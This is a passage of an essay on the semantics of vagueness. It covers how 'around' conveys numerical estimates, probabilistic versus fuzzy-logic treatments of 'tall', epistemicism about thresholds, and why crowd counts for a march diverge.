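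If she says "between 40 and 100", she cannot be wrong, but she doesn't convey that she favours 70. "Between 60 and 80" tells the listener more, but has a one in five chance of being false. She could add that she is 80% confident, but people rarely talk like that. If she says "around 70", she conveys her best guess without ruling out 85.

She doesn't know how many guests came, and "around" is a vague word. If 87 people came, "between 60 and 80" is false, but "around 70" is not clearly false. "Around" also leads to a sorites series. If 19 counts as around 30, 18 seems to as well, but nobody thinks that 19 must be between 20 and 30 because 20 is. People can also say "between exactly 60 and exactly 80", but "around exactly 70" sounds odd.

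In Égré and colleagues' model, "around 70" means "within *y* of 70", where "around" doesn't specify *y*. The listener assigns probabilities to both *y* and the number of guests. Numbers close to 70 fall within more of the possible ranges than distant numbers do, so hearing "around 70" raises their probability the most.

Égré and Spector illustrate this with an event whose attendance was a multiple of ten from 0 to 80, each equally likely at first. The speaker's private evidence makes 40 by far the most likely. When the speaker says "around 40", the listener considers five ranges centred on 40, extending 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 on either side, and treats them as equally likely. All five ranges include 40, four include 30 and 50, and only one includes 0 and 80.

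| Attendance | Speaker's probability | Listener's, after "between 10 and 70" | Listener's, after "around 40" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 30 or 50 (each) | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 20 or 60 (each) | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 10 or 70 (each) | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 0 or 80 (each) | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

They compare the messages using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure from information theory. The surprise of learning something one gave probability *p* is −ln *p*. The divergence is how much more surprise the speaker should expect the listener to feel than she does when both learn the true number. It is 0.89 for "between 10 and 70" and 0.65 for "around 40", so the vague message brings the listener closer to what the speaker believes. Narrower intervals do worse. "Between 30 and 50" has an infinite divergence because it excludes numbers the speaker gives a small probability.

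The comparison covers only exact numbers and intervals. If the speaker said "There is a 96% chance that it was 30, 40 or 50" and the listener divided the probability evenly within each group, the divergence would be only about 0.24. Égré and Spector acknowledge that a full description of the speaker's probabilities would do better than any vague word, but they leave such messages out because they are cumbersome. A fuller model would penalize long sentences. They have therefore shown only that "around" can do better than precise intervals, not that it can do better than every precise message.

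People sometimes say "around" even when they know the exact number. A teacher who knows that exactly 19 children came to class may say "around 20" because the exact number does not matter. It would be odd for her to say "around 18", because 18 is not a round number and listeners would think she was unsure of the count.

### "Two or four or six"

Speakers can also leave a number open without using a vague word. "Two or four or six people came" is true if four people came and false if five did, and anyone who understands the sentence knows this without counting. Égré contrasts it with a sentence containing "many", whose truth depends on both the number of people and a threshold that isn't fixed. A speaker can therefore use vague or precise words whether or not she knows the exact number.

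| | The speaker knows the number | The speaker does not know it |
|---|---|---|
| Precise words | "Nineteen children came" | "Two or four or six people came" |
| Vague words | "Around 20 children came", said by the teacher | "Around 70 people came", said by the party guest |

The economist Barton Lipman defined a language as vague if a speaker sometimes describes the same observation with one word and sometimes with another. This definition doesn't refer to what the words mean. For example, a speaker might call people of 180 cm "short" and people of 190 cm "tall", and choose between the two words at random for people of 185 cm. Lipman proved that cooperative speakers never gain by choosing at random. If one word works better at 185 cm, the speaker should always use it, and if both work equally well, she loses nothing by settling on either.

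Égré and Spector accept the proof but reject the definition. They imagine a person who calls squares "rectangles" half the time and "rhombuses" the other half. Her usage varies, but both words are precise and true of squares, and she isn't ignorant of anything, so the variation has neither a semantic nor an epistemic source. Halpern's rough definition avoids this problem because it requires people to affirm and deny the same thing, and she never denies that a square is a rectangle. Conversely, the party guest could say "around 70" every time she had the same evidence, and "around" would still be vague.

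### Two people and one threshold

When a sentence is about several people, uncertainty about a word affects it differently from uncertainty about the facts. Suppose the colleague has also seen Nour, whose height she estimates at 178 cm, again with a standard deviation of 4 cm. Her errors in estimating the two women's heights are independent, but the same threshold for "tall" applies to both women.

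| | Before measuring | After measuring both at 178 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Safia is tall | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Safia and Nour are both tall | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Safia is taller than 180 cm | 0.31 | 0 |
| Both are taller than 180 cm | 0.10 | 0 |

The measurement makes it less probable that Safia is tall but *more* probable that both women are. Once the colleague knows they are the same height, she knows that either both are tall or neither is. Before the measurement, neither simple rule for "and" gives the right answer. The minimum rule of fuzzy logic would give 0.38, and multiplying the probabilities would give 0.14. After the measurement, the minimum rule is correct, because only uncertainty about the shared threshold remains.

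This helps interpret an experiment by Cremers and Kalvelyte (2024), in *An Empirical Comparison of Semantics for Quantified Vague Sentences*. They recruited 295 people online and showed each one eight items with their measurements, such as eight students with their heights. Participants used sliders to rate how well an adjective like "tall" applied to each item. They then rated sentences such as "All of the students are tall", or sentences that named two or three of the items.

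Cremers and Kalvelyte asked which version of fuzzy logic best predicted the ratings of whole sentences from the ratings of single items. If a participant rates "tall" at 0.8 for one student and 0.6 for another, the minimum rule predicts 0.6 for "Both are tall", multiplication predicts 0.48, and Łukasiewicz's rule predicts 0.4. The minimum rule did best in borderline cases. For some kinds of sentence, the other two did worse than a constant guess of 0.5.

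Degrees of truth and a single unknown threshold both predict this result. With a single threshold, both students are tall exactly when the shorter one is, so participants who know the heights should give "both are tall" the same probability as "the shorter one is tall", 0.6. Cremers and Kalvelyte prove that, for the kinds of sentence they tested, the minimum-rule logic is equivalent to a probabilistic form of Williamson's epistemicism. The two differ on sentences such as "Tek is tall and Tim is not", where only the minimum rule gives a value above 0.

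### Does an uncertain threshold concede epistemicism?

All these calculations treat the threshold as a number that people do not know, like Safia's height, and epistemicists think it really is one. Cremers and Kalvelyte remark that most recent probabilistic models can be seen as implementing the epistemic approach, since a sentence in these models is either true or false once the threshold has a value.

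Frazee and Beaver, in *Vagueness is Rational Under Uncertainty*, come close to accepting this. They analyse "Xena is tall" as the claim that her height exceeds some standard, and hold that every such sentence is either true or false. Neither speaker nor hearer has special access to the standard, so both must estimate it from their experience of how people have used "tall". Frazee and Beaver call the appearance of indeterminate facts behind vague sentences an illusion, but their definition of vagueness does not depend on that opinion. Someone who accepts "Xena is taller than 1.8 m" can say whether any exact height is compatible with the claim, whereas someone who accepts "Xena is tall" cannot be certain even about 2 m, since the standard might be higher still.

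*A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials* (Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues, 2025) explicitly adopts Williamson's view, treating "just", "recently", "some time ago" and "long time ago" as having sharp but unknown boundaries. The data are people's ratings of sentences such as "Tom had his birthday recently", given that his birthday was one day ago. Participants always knew how long ago the event was, so they could be unsure only about the word. But the formula for each adverb is a bell curve around a typical case, with no boundary. The nearer an event is to that case, the better the adverb fits. A degree theorist could use the same curve and interpret its height as a degree of truth.

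Égré and colleagues deny that their model needs a hidden cut-off. To choose her words well, a speaker needs to know how listeners will interpret "around", which depends on the probabilities they give to the different ranges. The calculation doesn't require any of the ranges to be correct. They add that one could rewrite the model with degrees of truth and get the same results. They see it as a way to give "around" the flexibility that Wright thought such words have, but they leave detailed discussion of the epistemicist's possible replies for another occasion.

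Their position seems right, as a survey helps to show. Suppose researchers ask 100 people for the lowest height they would call tall, and the answers average 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm. The average for the whole population is then uncertain by about 0.5 cm. With 10,000 people, that uncertainty would fall to about 0.05 cm, but the standard deviation of the answers would still be about 5 cm. More data make the curve more accurate without making it narrower. If the curve describes differences between speakers, then 0.34 is the share of speakers who would call a woman of 178 cm tall, and a larger survey will not change it to 0 or 1.

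An epistemicist can use the same curve to represent uncertainty about a single cut-off shared by all speakers. She then has to explain why that uncertainty should be as wide as the spread of people's answers, when she might have expected a large survey to reduce it. She may reply that a survey of usage cannot locate the cut-off because nobody knows how usage fixes it. That reply is consistent, but it rests on her theory of meaning rather than on the probabilities.

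Lipman suggests instead that people who can't say whether someone is tall are unsure how most people would classify her, or how best to describe her to others. The survey would reveal how most people would classify her, which is a fact about speakers. Once people knew that 34% of speakers would call her tall, they would have no hidden cut-off left to look for.

### Who counts as one person?

Counts can also be semantically vague, because the number can depend on the rule for counting. Halpern sets this aside by assuming that everyone has agreed on such matters as whether a pregnant woman counts as one person or two.

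Suppose the turnstiles count 9,990 people into a stadium, and 15 of them are women each expecting one child. If each of these women counts as one person, there are fewer than 10,000 people in the stadium. If each counts as two, there are 10,005. Two stewards could know everything about the people in the stadium and still disagree about whether there are at least 10,000.

In Halpern's structures, these stewards interpret Crowd(10,000) differently, so it is no longer an objective proposition. But in a stadium with 9,640 people, the rule for counting would matter only if at least 360 of the women were pregnant. So the rule matters only when the crowd is close to the number in question, much as the threshold for "tall" hardly matters for a woman of 160 cm.

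### Two figures for one march

For demonstrations, the question of what to count can matter far more. Consider an imaginary march along an avenue and several side streets. The police announce 20,000 people and the organisers 60,000. The true figures depend on the time and the place:

| | Avenue only | Avenue and side streets |
|---|---|---|
| Present at the busiest moment | 24,000 | 30,000 |
| Present at any time | 36,000 | 45,000 |

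The police meant the number of people on the avenue at the busiest moment. They multiplied the avenue's area, 16,000 square metres, by an estimated density of 1.25 people per square metre. The true density was 1.5, so their figure is 4,000 too low. The organisers meant everyone who took part at any time on any street. They correctly estimated that 30,000 people were present at the busiest moment, then doubled this to allow for people who came early or late. They should have multiplied by 1.5, so their figure is 15,000 too high.

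The announcements differ by 40,000. Estimation errors account for 4,000 + 15,000 = 19,000 of this. The other 21,000 arises because the two sides counted different things, whose true sizes were 45,000 and 24,000, and it would remain if both sides had estimated perfectly.

We cannot divide the 21,000 any further without choosing an arbitrary order. If we first add the people who came and went on the avenue, they add 12,000 and the side streets then add 9,000. If we add the side streets first, they add 6,000 and the people who came and went then add 15,000.

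Researchers who watch from a footbridge may add a third figure. Suppose they count 27,000 marchers passing the bridge, and a survey shows that 75% of those who marched along the avenue passed it. They calculate that 27,000 ÷ 0.75 = 36,000 people marched along the avenue. This total measures something different from the police and organisers' figures, so it is not a compromise between them. It may also be wrong if the survey is inaccurate. If the true share was 70%, the total was about 38,600, and if it was 80%, the total was 33,750.

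If the organisers gave a figure for the avenue at the busiest moment, most of the dispute would disappear. They would no longer have to guess how many people came and went, and that guess was the source of their error. If they put the number at 24,000, they would differ from the police by only 4,000. So the choice of what to count also affects which estimation errors matter.

The difference between counting at the busiest moment and counting over the whole day is closer to ambiguity than to vagueness, because each side can say which it meant. But "took part" is vague even when everyone has the whole day and all the streets in mind. Suppose 45,000 people walked with the march and another 2,000 stood on the kerb and joined in the chants. Even with a complete video of what each of them did, the police and the organisers could disagree about whether at least 46,000 people took part.
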